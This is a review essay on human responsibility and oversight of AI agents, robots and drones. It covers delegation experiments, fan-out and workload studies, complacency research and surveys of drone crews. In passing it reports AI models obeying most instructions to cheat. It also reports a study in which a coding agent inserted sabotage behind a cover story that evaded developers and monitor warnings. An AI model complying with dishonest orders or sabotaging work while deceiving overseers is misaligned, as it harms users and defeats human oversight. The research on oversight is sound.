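*Don't blame me* tested how responsible people feel when an AI can remove some of their options rather than just recommend one. The 274 participants watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the participant's group, the AI left all six available or grayed out the ones it considered unsafe, leaving four, two or one. For the first nine videos, the right action was always among those left. The researchers set up the tenth video so that the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

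People with only one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, but there was no detectable difference among those with two or more. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment with a different pattern, in which the sense of agency rose from one option to a medium number and rose again at the maximum. However, the first experiment measured responsibility rather than sense of agency, and people can feel more in control when they have more options without feeling more to blame for a crash.

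Participants with several options took responsibility for the last crash, which nobody could have prevented, because they thought another choice might have saved the drone. Their sense of responsibility depended on how much choice they seemed to have, so an employer could increase it by adding options that do nothing. The researchers warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

The paper is inconsistent about whether people shifted responsibility to the AI. According to its abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups, but according to its results, they differed significantly between the group with one option and the group with six. Ratings of the developer did not change. The discrepancy matters because displacing responsibility means assigning it to someone or something else. If the participants with one option did not rate the AI as more responsible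 than those with six did, they may simply have noticed that they had not decided anything.

An approval prompt for a software agent resembles the condition with one option, since it proposes one action and lets the overseer refuse. Participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions, and those with one option did so in 22 of about 700. But rejecting everything could not save the drone, whereas refusing an agent's command usually leaves things as they were. An overseer who can safely refuse has two real options and should feel responsible for what she approves, though she may feel more like the participants with one option if refusing means a missed deadline and an angry manager.

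### Sharing blame with an AI or with a colleague

The experiments so far fit the view that a machine takes some of the responsibility away from a person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite. In four studies, 1,801 people recruited online read about a person who processed bank loans in a team of two, with either an AI system or a human colleague. In most versions, an audit then found the team responsible for serious harm, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The story did not indicate which member had made the mistake.

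When participants imagined themselves on the team, they assigned themselves more responsibility if they worked with an AI than if they worked with a human colleague. On a 100-point scale, the ratings were 48 with an AI and 41 with a colleague in the first study, 59 and 48 in the third, and 56 and 45 in the fourth. When participants judged someone else on the team, they also assigned that person more responsibility for working with an AI, by 9 to 14 points. The gap was about as large for a filing error that made colleagues work overtime as for falsified financial information.

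Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as having little autonomy. Since it works within limits that others set, people infer that the human must be the one with discretion. In their second study, people rated the AI as much less autonomous, and those ratings statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But that study asked only about a third person, so applying the explanation to people who take the blame themselves is an extrapolation. The researchers also tested whether people accepted blame because AI threatened their sense of worth, or because it seemed to have less of a mind, and found no support for either.

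The scale may explain part of the result. In the later studies, participants moved a slider between themselves and their teammate, so any point they did not give to the AI went to them. Someone who thinks it makes little sense to blame software would move the slider toward herself without feeling any more guilt. The first study's slider ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", which comes closer to measuring how responsible participants felt, and the gap was smallest in that study. That could be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the later sliders exaggerated the effect. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning that they did not publicly commit to their analyses in advance.

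Even so, the findings count against the idea that people blame the machine whenever they can, because participants blamed the AI less than they blamed a human colleague. But they did blame it. Someone who gave herself 56 of the 100 points left 44 for the AI. If people thought AI could not bear blame at all, they should have kept nearly all the points. The findings therefore only partly support the idea that an overseer feels solely responsible for her machines.

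People were harder on others than on themselves. Participants in the fourth study gave the human beside an AI 64 points when judging an employee called Jo, and 56 when judging themselves. Experiments on what observers think have had similar results. For *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), 260 people read about a hospital's AI triage system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. They held the nurse who operated it about equally responsible whether the system needed her approval or only let her intervene, but much less responsible if she had no role once the system was running.

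A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the hospital's arrangements met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions for proper control of the system. When they did not, participants held the IT staff and the hospital's board more responsible, but held the nurse no less responsible. This is close to what Elish feared, since bad design did not protect the person at the screen from blame. It also means that if an overseer on the loop feels less responsible than one in the loop, the public will not hold them correspondingly less responsible.

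### Asking a machine to cheat

Ratings of responsibility do not show whether people behave any worse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured behavior directly. The project included 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants, according to *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025). In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of examples for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

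About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose examples and only 15% of those who turned the dial. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures among those who delegated. The dial figure may somewhat understate honesty, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers people reported.

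Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of asking for a lie. Writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" forces a person to spell out the lie, whereas turning a dial toward profit lets her leave the lying to the machine. Similarly, the ghost players reported that they did not feel they had caused an outcome they had not specified. Here people went further and used a vague instruction to get an outcome they would not have specified. Bandura's theory would predict this. However, Köbis and colleagues found no clear pattern when they asked about moral emotions at the end of their studies, so they can't show that the dial made anyone feel less guilty.

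Vagueness seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. In one experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. They said that about a quarter of their instructions called for some cheating, and they did not reliably ask the machine to cheat more than the human. A small difference did appear in a tax game where the tax went to the Red Cross. Participants intended human agents to declare 85% of their income and machines 83%.

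The larger difference was in how often the agents refused. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), so the exact rates are out of date, but the broader point does not depend on them. A manager with twenty human subordinates has twenty people who might object to a bad order. If she replaces them with agents that comply, only she is left to object, and the experiments with the dial suggest that her conscience may restrain her less than before.

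People may even seek out a machine to share responsibility for an uncomfortable choice. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger and let them involve ChatGPT, although doing so made the experiment much longer. About 35% involved it, and they gave the stranger significantly less. Participants were more likely to involve ChatGPT if they saw the AI as more responsible or had a stronger concern for others. The second finding makes it less likely that the selfish participants had simply chosen the AI. It also suggests that the people most at risk of using a machine to excuse a selfish choice are those whose conscience would otherwise have stopped them.

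Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that people who let artificial agents play for them acted more for the common good in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The same paper describes an older experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money tended to choose the one who would give away the least. Whether people delegate selfishly thus depends on what they stand to gain.

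### Why the results differ

The largest apparent conflict is between the cadets, who felt less responsible with an AI, and the imaginary loan officers, who felt more. However, the cadets compared working with an AI to deciding almost unaided, while the loan officers compared it to working with a human colleague. Both results would be correct if people feel most responsible alone, somewhat less with an AI and least with a colleague. This ordering is a conjecture, because none of these experiments measured felt responsibility in all three situations, but nothing in the data contradicts it.

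The tasks also gave participants different information. The cadets knew exactly what the computer had contributed because they had just read its recommendation, whereas the loan officer in the story knew only that the team had erred. Without knowing who did what, participants who read the story had to rely on a general assumption about who is in charge when a person works with software, and most people assume the person is. An overseer who has read and approved an agent's proposal is more like the cadets, while one who learns weeks later that something went wrong on her watch is more like the loan officer. The same overseer may therefore feel little responsibility when she approves a proposal and a good deal after an audit.

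That possibility makes the timing of the measurements important. The cadets rated their responsibility after a block of decisions, without being accused of anything, whereas the drone overseers had just seen a crash and the loan officers had just read an audit. The feeling of responsibility that matters for preventing harm is the one a person has before she approves an action, and none of the ratings measures that. Binding was meant to provide a measurement closer to the moment of action, but its results with the cadets were mixed. The cheating experiments come closest, because the researchers could see what instructions participants gave before anything had happened.

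Choice accounts for much of the remaining variation. People felt responsible when they had chosen the heading, the direction of the ghost or one of at least two actions. They felt less responsible when they engaged a heading that the autopilot had chosen or pressed the only button available. A recommendation falls in between, since the cadets could ignore it but had a reason not to.

Each experiment paired a person with a single machine or program, and in most of them the harm was imaginary, such as an ally's death on a radar grid or an applicant's lost loan. The Red Cross and the strangers in the money game lost real money, but only small sums. Having more machines might still matter because it changes conditions that these experiments did vary. A programmer with a hundred agents can't specify each step, so she has to give broad goals, and she is more likely to accept whatever action an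 agent proposes than to choose among several. In the laboratory, giving broad goals and accepting a proposed action were both associated with a weaker sense of ownership or worse conduct.

Nyilasy and colleagues call for studies of larger teams, which could use the same slider. A person who keeps 56 points of blame when working with one AI might see ten AIs as ten teammates, each as much to blame as the first, and keep only about 11. If she sees all ten as one system, she would still keep 56. If she sees each new agent as one more thing that she alone must answer for, she should keep more than 56.

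## Experiments on how carefully people check, alone, with a partner and with many machines

An overseer can judge only what she has time to look at, however responsible she feels. Engineers have been estimating for over twenty years how many robots one person can run, and psychologists have measured how carefully people check the work of machines and colleagues. Few experiments combine these two lines of research by varying the number of machines, and those mostly measure speed, mistakes and workload.

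### How many machines one person can keep up with

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can keep working while nobody attends to it. After that it needs a person for a while, and engineers call this period the interaction time. Together they give the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

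Suppose a robot runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. During those ten minutes, its operator can attend to five other robots for two minutes each, so she can run six in all (10 ÷ 2 + 1). A seventh would stand idle until she reached it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed an equation like this to measure how many robots of a given kind one user can run. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used the related idea of neglect tolerance to work out how a robot's autonomy and interface affect what else the person can do.

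Six is probably optimistic, because the formula leaves out most of the waiting. A robot may have to wait while the operator finishes with another one, works out what has happened since she last looked, and fixes the problem. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Cummings and colleagues allowed for these delays, the number of vehicles one person could manage fell by 36% to 67%. That would leave the operator in the example with two to four robots.

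Other models give higher numbers. In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest workable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate, and its size depended on the order in which the operator dealt with the robots. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a model that they found more accurate than earlier ones. Fan-out is best treated as a rough guide for designers.

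A more serious flaw in the formula, for the moral question, is that the operator can change the interaction time herself. If she gives each robot thirty seconds instead of two minutes, her fan-out rises from 6 to 21 (10 ÷ 0.5 + 1). The formula gives the same result whether she has become quicker at judging or has stopped judging. Olsen and Goodrich wanted designers to reduce the effort of interaction without making the robots less effective. But effectiveness usually means completing the task, and a robot can do that and still hurt someone.

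Suppose each agent raises one serious decision every ten minutes, and judging one properly takes 60 seconds. Seven agents then fill 70% of the overseer's time, and ten fill all of it. With twenty agents, she has at most 30 seconds per decision, so she must either judge each one in half the time it needs or leave half of them unjudged.

Even seven agents are harder to manage than the 70% suggests, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and the agents keep working in the meantime, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 70 seconds before she starts on a request. With nine agents the average wait is four and a half minutes, even though she is still free a tenth of the time. If she is on the loop, a harmful action may be over by then. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warned in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation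 in Human Control* that an operator who does not get to an urgent task in time could cause a catastrophe, and they looked for ways to help operators direct their attention to the right place.

Programmers seem to have arrived at similar numbers by trial and error. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organization who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who could hand small, separate problems to twenty agents in the cloud. They had started running several agents to fill the time spent waiting for one. One reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" with five or six running. Some also didn't notice when an agent stalled or needed an answer, or lost track of which agent was working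 on what.

### A partner, human or robot

When one person has too much to check, one response is to add a second checker. Engineers duplicate machine parts for a similar reason. If each part fails one time in ten, two independent parts will both fail only one time in a hundred. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether the same reasoning works for people.

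The 36 participants, nearly all students, sat at a simulated control desk for a chemical plant. They had to order chemicals, change the coolant and watch an automated system that diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two readings. The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes and got all of them right, although the researchers had told participants that it was not perfect. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

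People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner each checked 85. Pairs together checked 125, counting a diagnosis as checked if either partner had verified it. The difference between 125 and 112 could be due to chance. If both partners had kept up the solo rate and skipped diagnoses independently, the formula that Darley and Latané used for bystanders would predict about 137. Cymek and colleagues conclude that people's reduced effort can cancel the benefit of a second checker. That conclusion is a little strong, because an experiment of this size could easily have missed a real gain of 13 checks. But the partners clearly did less than they would have alone, and the gap widened during the session as the solo workers checked slightly more and the partners slightly less.

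This is what psychologists call social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. It is closely related to diffusion of responsibility, but the participants' answers don't show a simple drop in felt responsibility. Those with a partner knew that they were not solely responsible for the monitoring, yet they felt about as liable as people working alone. They still did a quarter less monitoring.

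Adding still more people might make the checking less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan, who assumed that each new member makes the individuals in a crew about 15% less reliable. On that assumption, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

People seem to loaf less when they expect someone to look at their individual work. In the two experiments in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Those who shared it but expected feedback on their own performance did about as well as solo workers, and their teams did better than one person. An overseer whose name is on every approval may therefore check carefully even when a filter checks after her, if she expects someone to read the log.

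In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and two colleagues asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student had looked at. Some students worked alone. Others had a robot partner, an arm called Panda, which had supposedly inspected the boards first and marked the defects. The marks covered every defect on the first 240 boards but left out five on the last 80.

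Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups searched in almost the same way, uncovering around 90% of each board and speeding up from about 19 seconds an image to about 11. Both groups rated their effort as high and said they felt responsible for the task, again with no reliable difference between them. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse over the board but paid less attention to what it uncovered.

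The evidence for the drop is weak. The researchers had predicted it, but the reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would put it near .07. The design also can't separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of having seen 240 boards without a robot error. Still, the result contrasts with the experiment on Belgian cadets, who said they felt less responsible when a computer advised them but took just as long over hard decisions. The students felt no less responsible but apparently missed more. How responsible people feel is a poor guide to how well they check, and so is how long they take.

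Something similar happens when people check software. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people reviewing the work of an AI agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, so a log would have shown plenty of activity, but they often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Long and colleagues describe an experiment in which over 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage, and 94% did not notice it. Even when a monitoring program displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some explained that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. The developers missed the sabotage because they read too little of the code or believed the agent's cover story, not because they had too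 many agents to oversee.

### Reliable machines and rare mistakes

The students with the robot had good reason to relax, since it had been right for about an hour. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how such a record affects people's checking. Forty people flew a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for faults. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the faults, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

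After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had performed steadily were much worse at noticing the faults it missed, which Parasuraman and colleagues call complacency. But when participants had nothing to do except watch the systems, they detected faults very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So people missed faults because they had other work, as an overseer with many agents always does, and they took their attention away from the part that seemed to be under control. They were still able to watch a machine, and they hadn't stopped caring whether the aircraft had a fault.

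Rare mistakes cause a further problem, because people who search for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a laboratory version of airport baggage screening in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Mitroff and Biggs found a larger gap among players of an airport-security game, as reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and other studies in which drivers overlooked road hazards that had become rare.

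To explain why people miss rare targets, psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target (such as a gun in a bag) from everything else, from criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she says a target is there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, which made them much readier to say that no target was there. Their sensitivity did not reliably change.

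Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and an overseer can tell them apart from the harmless ones fairly well (a sensitivity, d′, of 2). With a neutral criterion, she would stop about 8 harmful requests and 157 harmless ones. If she required stronger evidence before stopping a request, raising her criterion by three-quarters of a unit, she would stop about 6 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones. She would let through about two more harmful actions but avoid about 117 needless refusals. That is an improvement if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but not if the two extra harmful actions kill somebody.

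The shift to a stricter criterion is therefore not a moral failure in itself, and anyone who wants to get through a day's work has to make some such trade. The moral question is whether the overseer weighs a death differently from a lost file when she makes it. The search experiments can't show this, because they vary how often targets appear but seldom vary the harm a miss would cause. If an experimenter varied that harm while keeping harmful requests equally rare and equally hard to spot, an engaged overseer should refuse more readily when a mistake could kill.

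Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that they were right to say no. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the reverse and begin to count doubtful cases as targets. An overseer probably gets something like the harmful kind of feedback, because she approves hundreds of commands and nothing breaks. The size of the average shift is uncertain, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, and because Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

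Some researchers dispute that a stricter criterion is the main cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people often miss rare targets because they answer too fast, out of habit, and that many correct the mistake if they have the chance. A chance to take back an approval would therefore help an overseer who clicks too fast, as long as the agent hasn't yet acted, but not one who has stopped paying attention. A second person may not help either, since having two people search together did not improve the detection of rare targets in a series of experiments described in *Individual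 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Twenty agents of the same quality produce twenty times as many harmful requests as one agent, and twenty times as many harmless ones, so adding agents does not in itself change the share of requests that are harmful. In practice, though, that share tends to be smaller in large fleets, and the fan-out formula shows why. One person can supervise twenty agents only if each can run for a long time without her, and people usually leave an agent alone for that long only if it seldom goes wrong. Someone with a large fleet will therefore tend to have agents that rarely make errors and plenty of other things to do. Parasuraman and the search researchers found that people performed worst under those conditions, even with no fleet to supervise.

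### From three robots to a hundred

In an early simulation, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) varied the number of machines directly by having twelve people operate one, two or four drones. The participants either did the work by hand, approved the computer's proposals, or let the computer act unless they objected. They performed clearly better when approving proposals than under either of the other arrangements. Requiring a person's approval therefore seems to have been practical as well as prudent for small numbers of drones, but people now worry about numbers far larger than four.

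Bahodi and colleagues compared three robots with six. Their 22 participants, mostly university students, watched simulated robots move back and forth over a map, as a drone might when surveying a field. Every five seconds, a robot began to veer off its path. If nobody intervened within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped. A warning icon appeared in a list beside the map in half of the runs, while in the rest participants had to notice the deviation themselves.

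With warnings, doubling the number of robots made no reliable difference to how long they stayed off course or how often they broke down. Without warnings, participants with six robots reacted more slowly, and the robots corrected themselves before anyone intervened in 18% of cases, compared with a median of zero in every other condition. Several participants said they had meant to step in but weren't fast enough. One said "I don't think it really mattered that much" how many robots there were, compared with whether there were warnings.

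With the warnings, however, many participants stopped watching the map and just waited for the next icon, and some said they had lost their overview. This is a problem if the warning system covers only the kinds of trouble its designers thought of, because an overseer who attends only to icons won't notice the rest.

People also thought the robots were more capable when there were six of them instead of three, and a few said they had become more willing to let the robots sort out their own problems. Bahodi and colleagues kept the total number of deviations the same, so each of six robots went wrong half as often as each of three. Participants may have trusted the robots more because they noticed this, rather than because there were more robots. Each run also lasted only two and a half minutes, which is too short for the kind of complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found after twenty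 minutes.

Long and colleagues tested whether a better display helps developers supervise software agents. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with their usual tools and with a dashboard that tracked the agents, recorded what they had done and showed which ones needed attention. With the dashboard, developers finished tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at the busiest moment. They also said keeping track took less effort, and 14 of the 16 preferred the dashboard. But they did not feel significantly more in control or think they had become better at redirecting an agent that was going wrong. Long and colleagues conclude that a display can make parallel work easier to follow without making it easier to verify. The developers chose how many agents to run, so the experiment can't show how an extra agent affects a person's checking.

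The largest numbers of machines come from the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the program's field exercises at US Army urban training sites. According to ZME Science, two experienced commanders took turns in shifts totaling 1.5 to 3 hours a day. The largest mission involved 110 drones, 30 ground vehicles and up to 50 additional vehicles. Coded markers around the site represented thousands of hazards, some of which moved or took several robots to deal with.

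The commanders chose plays, as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments as the plays unfolded. They did not drive the vehicles. "A single human can't do that," Adams told Oregon State University. Every ten minutes, the commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue. The researchers also estimated workload from heart rate, posture and speech. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commanders completed their missions. Overload tended to occur when a commander had to devise new tactics or reassign vehicles, and depended less on the number of vehicles.

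Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots on realistic missions. The trials support that, but they provide little evidence about what happens to any single decision. A commander who chooses a play has judged a plan, while the software determines what each vehicle does. Nobody stood where the markers were, so the trials could not show whether a commander would have noticed a vehicle about to hurt a bystander. There were also only two commanders, and they gained practice as each exercise added more vehicles, so the effect of a larger swarm is hard to separate from the effect of practice.

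### Why workload doesn't settle the moral question

No experiment seems to have varied the number of machines and also measured how morally responsible the person felt for the machines' actions. The delivery-drone experiment in *Don't blame me* comes closest on responsibility, but it varied the number of choices, not the number of drones. Participants with a single option felt less responsible and decided faster than the others. An overseer with a large fleet might also feel less responsible and decide faster, though in that experiment a quick decision was usually sensible because the single option was nearly always right.

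The two experiments on shared checking measured responsibility, or something close to it, when people worked alone or with one partner. Neither a human partner nor a robot reliably changed the ratings. Both experiments were small, and their participants were looking after chemicals and circuit boards. Results with one partner also provide little evidence about working with fifty.

Workload can't stand in for the missing measure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can review. Repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this may go on for a long time before anything fails. If that is right, an overseer's workload might rise as agents are added and then fall when she stops scrutinizing requests, because approving by reflex is easy. She would then report a lower workload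 than a colleague who still asked of every request who might be hurt, and a manager who looked only at workload would choose the wrong person for retraining.

Counting completed missions and finished tasks has the same weakness, because most of an agent's actions harm nobody and the work gets done whether or not anyone considers the exceptions. Excluding participants can also hide disengagement. Bahodi and colleagues left one participant out of their analysis because that person preferred to watch the robots and never stepped in. That was reasonable in a study of warning icons, but in a study of moral engagement that participant might have been the most informative.

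A better experiment would separate the changes that usually come with a larger fleet. One group could oversee two agents and another twenty, with the same number of requests per hour, time per request and share of harmful requests. Any difference in what the groups refused would then come from the number of agents alone. Further groups could oversee twenty agents with less time per request, as in a real fleet, to show how much of any decline is due to haste.

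The harmful requests would also need to come in matched pairs, equally rare and equally hard to spot. One request in each pair would harm a person, and the other would damage a file that nobody needs. An overseer who refuses both equally often may just be good at catching errors. If she is more careful when someone could be hurt, she is weighing the harm, and the researchers could see whether that extra care shrinks as the number of agents grows. They could also ask some participants how responsible they feel just before they approve a request, but not all of them, since the question itself may make people more careful.

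## Surveys and interviews with drone crews

Drone crews have killed people by remote control since 2001, and military psychologists and outside researchers have surveyed and interviewed them about it. Their answers help to show whether people can stay morally engaged through a screen, which no experiment could test with real killings. The answers are harder to apply to one person overseeing many machines, because several people operate each drone.

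### A shift with a Reaper crew

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large armed drone that American and British crews fly by satellite, often from another continent. Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues write in *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences* that a crew usually has three members: a pilot, a sensor operator who runs the camera and guides the missile, and an intelligence officer who keeps in touch with analysts. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* describes their work based on 90 interviews in the Royal Air Force (with 45 serving crew members, 21 former ones and 24 spouses or partners) and on his visits to its two Reaper squadrons between 2016 and 2018.

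Most of the work is watching. A pilot told Lee that a crew might follow one man for weeks, until they knew exactly when he ate, drove to the mosque and relieved himself outdoors. They also saw him play with his children and help his wife. In the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, Tanner Yackley, a former American sensor operator, recalls that he worked with eight screens and more than 60 menus, and sometimes stayed over a target for eight hours, ready to fire. He usually learned his next mission only 16 hours ahead.

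In July 2016, Lee sat behind a sensor operator who was guiding a missile onto an ISIS fighter on a motorcycle. The operator held his breath for the half minute the missile was in the air, then said his heart was beating out of his chest. A crew may begin preparing a strike five or six times for each weapon it fires, often stopping because civilians come too close. One crew member found the canceled strikes harder to bear than the completed ones, because he had to leave a dangerous person free to hurt someone.

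The aircraft often stays overhead after a strike, so the crew sees the family's reaction when neighbors bring the body home. *Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House, 2017) recounts a case in which a pilot, also a father, waited hours for his target to walk far enough away from his child. The missile killed the man but not the child, who came back and began to arrange the pieces of his father into human shape. The pilot asked for another crew to take over.

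Crews drive home after a shift, and Blair and House estimate that someone could kill a person and be coaching a child's soccer team within the hour. The switch can also go the other way. A British sensor operator spent three days canoeing and caving with pupils from his local school, where he was a governor. Eighteen hours after he got back, he was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing to stop it.

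### What the surveys found

The US Air Force has repeatedly surveyed its own drone crews. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reports on an anonymous online survey completed by 1,094 Predator and Reaper crew members, about 49% of those invited. One questionnaire covered general distress over the past week, such as sadness, poor sleep and trouble getting along with people. About 11% of respondents scored above the threshold for high distress. The other questionnaire was a checklist for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A person with PTSD has faced or witnessed death or serious injury and, for more than a month, keeps reliving it, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge. On this checklist, 17 respondents (1.6%) had a high score.

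The researchers also asked each person to name their three main sources of stress. Crews named short staffing, long hours, changing shifts and extra administrative work, and nobody named combat. People who worked more than 50 hours a week were about twice as likely to report high distress. A crew's distress may therefore come only from its work schedule. But the question could easily miss moral distress, because someone who grieved over one strike a year might still rank three everyday problems above it.

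An earlier survey in 2010 found high distress in about 20% of crew members and high PTSD scores in 5%. Chappelle and colleagues suggest that the Air Force had since helped by placing psychologists in the units and making shifts more predictable. They also warn against comparing the two surveys directly, because in 2010 researchers handed out paper forms to groups of crew members. Respondents to the later survey were also newer to the job, and people with over two years in it were more likely to be distressed.

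Comparisons with other military personnel mostly find no more mental health problems among drone crews. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* reports that a 2013 study by Otto and Webber, covering 2003 to 2011, found about the same rate of psychological problems in drone operators as in pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Norrholm and colleagues describe a later study by Kieffer and Stahlman, which extended to 2019. In that study, drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft both had fewer mental health problems than the rest of the Air Force, while drone support staff had about as many as the rest. Norrholm and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the literature as a whole that drone crews have more psychiatric symptoms than crews who fly in their aircraft.

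*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used medical and personnel records to follow 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2,856 operated drones at some point. After adjustment for age, recent deployment and other differences, drone operators had a 34% lower rate of new PTSD diagnoses than other soldiers. Operators were also 35% less likely to take a screening questionnaire, and those who took it scored about the same as other soldiers.

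Nelson and colleagues find this reassuring but can't explain it. They suggest that the Army may choose resilient people for the job, that operators may hide symptoms to keep working, or that killing on a screen may lose its emotional impact with repetition. The last explanation would be worrying, because it would mean that operators might no longer be weighing each death.

The Israeli evidence comes from a much smaller group. For *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) gave questionnaires to 41 volunteers, some of them still in training. The average scores were below the cut-offs for both depression (4.8, with a cut-off of 8) and anxiety (33, with a cut-off of 38), but nine operators had mild depression and 11 passed the cut-off for anxiety. Operators with over three years in the job scored about twice as high for depression as newer ones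 (5.7 and 2.6). The difference might reflect what they had seen, but Gal and colleagues point out that it could also be ordinary career burnout.

### Why the rates differ

Chappelle's group has published PTSD rates of 1.6%, 4.3% and 6.2% for US Air Force drone crews. The 1.6% rate includes only people who scored at least 50 on a checklist that runs from 17 to 85. Chappelle and colleagues chose that strict threshold to exclude people whom a clinician would probably not diagnose. The 6.2% rate includes people whose answers met the criteria for PTSD symptoms. Neither rate is based on diagnoses, which require a clinician to examine the person.

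Haynes's *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators* describes a study that added clinical interviews to the checklist. Gal and colleagues report that the study found no current cases of PTSD due to remote warfare. It found higher levels of distress, but the distressed operators did not think remote warfare had contributed much.

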